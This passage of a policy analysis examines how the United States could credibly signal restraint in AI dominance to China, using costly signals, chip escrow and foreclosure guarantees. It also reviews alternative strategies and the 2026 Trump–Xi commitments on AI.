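The promise in the table's last row would let the United States keep its lead. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (February 2026), Liam Patell of the research group GovAI and Oliver Guest of IAPS examine how Washington could make that promise believable. They use "trampling" to mean using dominance in AI to threaten another country's survival, and "restraint" to mean choosing not to. They argue that restraint would serve the United States' own interests, because it too would benefit from avoiding a preventive war. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to try to improve its chances of winning a nuclear war.

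Patell and Guest identify two obstacles. The "power shift" problem is that a penalty large enough to restrain the United States today might be trivial once AI has made the country far richer and stronger. The "type shift" problem is that intentions can change. Voters may elect a more aggressive government, or the same leaders may become more ambitious when dominance is within reach. A restrained government with a 5% chance of turning aggressive each year would have about a 40% chance of doing so within ten years.

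A state can try to prove its intentions with costly signals, which are actions that would be too great a burden if it were lying. Patell and Guest consider four kinds, which differ in when the state bears the burden.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | A public pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Mobilizing troops in a crisis |
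| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base in a country it has promised to defend |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it recovers some of the cost if it keeps its word | Leaving assets with a third party |

The troops and the base show a willingness to fight, but the same method works poorly for showing restraint. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing extra to a restrained one, and either would lose 30 in a preventive war. The restrained government would give up as much as 30 to avoid the war. The aggressive one would give up as much as 130, because peace also gives it the chance to dominate. China would learn nothing from a sacrifice that a restrained government would make, because an aggressive one would make it too. Installment costs also fail to distinguish the two.

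Tying hands can work only if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the gain. If an aggressive government would gain 100 by breaking a public pledge and lose 20 as a penalty, it would still come out 80 ahead. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president much for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Other governments might no longer be able to impose any penalty.

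They see more promise in reducible costs. The United States could put assets in escrow with a third party, which would return them only if the United States kept its word. An asset worth 110 would outweigh the gain of 100 from breaking its word. But if an aggressive government saw a 50% chance of seizing the asset back by force, the deposit would have to be worth more than 200. A government that knew when the asset was due back could also wait to attack until it had been returned.

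Patell and Guest suggest avoiding the timing problem by housing many American AI chips in another country. American companies could keep using the chips remotely, so the deposit could last indefinitely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could destroy the chips. The host would need to be one that China trusted and the United States could not easily coerce.

"Foreclosure guarantees" go further, by making trampling difficult or impossible. An AI system might be unable to design certain weapons, or might refuse to do so even if the US government asked. A missile might disable itself on entering a rival's airspace. Such a limit is easier to check than a rule against striking first, because the missile only has to detect its location, not determine whether someone has attacked.

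No one yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably. A harmless system might also help build a more dangerous successor, or make a scientific discovery that human engineers could turn into a weapon. A rival would have to be sure that the United States had no other weapons without the same limits. A partial guarantee could still help if it made an American first strike likely to fail.

Other measures are possible now, though each is weaker. AI companies could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could demand more say over attacks and covert operations, but the definitions would matter. An earlier bill, the War Powers Consultation Act of 2014, defined a significant conflict as a combat operation involving American forces for more than a week. A surprise attack by autonomous weapons might involve no troops and end in hours.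 Public rules for secret AI weapons could also alarm China by suggesting that such weapons were coming.

Patell and Guest think the United States would find it very hard to prove its restraint to a rival that was sure of both American dominance and an American desire to trample it. But an actual rival might doubt that dominance is possible, that the United States is about to achieve it, or that Washington would abuse it. Suppose China would attack if it saw more than a 10% chance of being trampled. If it were certain that the United States would become dominant, American efforts to show restraint would have to bring its estimate of the chance of abuse down to 10% or less. If it saw a 50% chance that dominance was possible, and a 50% chance that the United States would achieve it if so, an estimate of 40% or less would be enough (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1). The promise of restraint might also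 need to last only until China caught up.

China's policies suggest it is closer to the uncertain case today. The United States could therefore reassure China more easily now than after a breakthrough that convinced Beijing that dominance was possible.

### Arrangements that need less trust

Mazarr proposes an alternative to MAIM, "Resilient Equilibrium," in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They could also cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Mazarr would support the promises with better intelligence, enough investment to keep the United States from falling decisively behind, and above all resilience. Resilience includes protecting AI facilities and preparing society for cyberattacks and other disruption.

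Under Mazarr's plan, China would give up a threat that is hard to carry out and gain some protection from American strikes, which are more feasible. Either country could break its promise not to attack at any time, but the victim would still have its defenses. But the plan depends on neither country falling far behind. The United States can pay to keep up, while China may be unable to, so the plan would reassure Beijing only if AI progress was gradual or the gap stayed small.

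Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy does not need a deal. They want the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster however AI develops, and to keep as many options open as it can, rather than try to win the race or slow it. The strategy draws on developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

A trailing state could adopt a similar strategy. China could disperse its compute, make its nuclear forces harder to find and prepare defenses against AI-enabled weapons. In the earlier model of war, this would raise p₂, its chance of winning later, and so reduce its reason to attack now. Neither side could cheat, because the strategy requires no promises. But American resilience would also make Chinese sabotage less effective, which would weaken Beijing's bargaining position. Rideout is therefore more attractive to a state that mainly wants to survive than to one that wants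 a share of the leader's gains.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September, and in Shenzhen on November 19, and they plan to meet a fourth time in mid-December. Their public commitments on AI from September and November differ in how firmly they bind each government.

| Commitment | Who announced it | How |
|---|---|---|
| A channel for communicating about AI incidents (September) | The White House | Official statement |
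| A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (September) | The White House | Official statement |
| Human involvement in military decisions that use AI (November) | Scott Bessent | Television interview |

The White House described the September commitments. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) cites it for the incident channel, and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports its statement that the dialogue would meet by November. Beijing did not immediately comment on the White House statements, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Washington's account of what the two leaders agreed is weaker evidence than a text signed by both.

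The November commitment has a weaker basis. Bessent told CNBC the day after the Shenzhen meeting that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military operation, but Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work. The narrower commitment that President Biden and Xi made in November 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, had a firmer basis because both governments recorded it in their written summaries.

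None of the 2026 commitments slows AI development, admits inspectors, gives China more chips or limits what the United States may do with its lead. Xi asked for more in Shenzhen, urging the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). One would expect those positions from a trailing state that would benefit from limits and a leader that would lose from them. But Xi's call for safety was too general to show what limits China would accept on its own AI.

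The talks also give each side reason for its doubts. AsiaOne reports that Bessent wanted American labs to keep their lead because he saw it as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that Washington would accept only deals that kept China behind, especially since Washington had tightened its chip controls that same week. American officials who share Bessent's view would see China as a growing threat as it caught up, and would hesitate to help it. Bessent said the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition," which may explain why the two sides could reach it.

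The incident channel could be useful despite its modest scope. If an American model broke into Chinese servers by accident, Washington could use the channel to explain before Beijing decided that it was under attack. But Beijing might not believe the explanation, because a government responsible for deliberate sabotage would have reason to offer the same one.

Trump and Xi are next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami. Both governments would give up little by publishing the same sentence on human control of military AI, and doing so would show that they share the commitment Bessent described.
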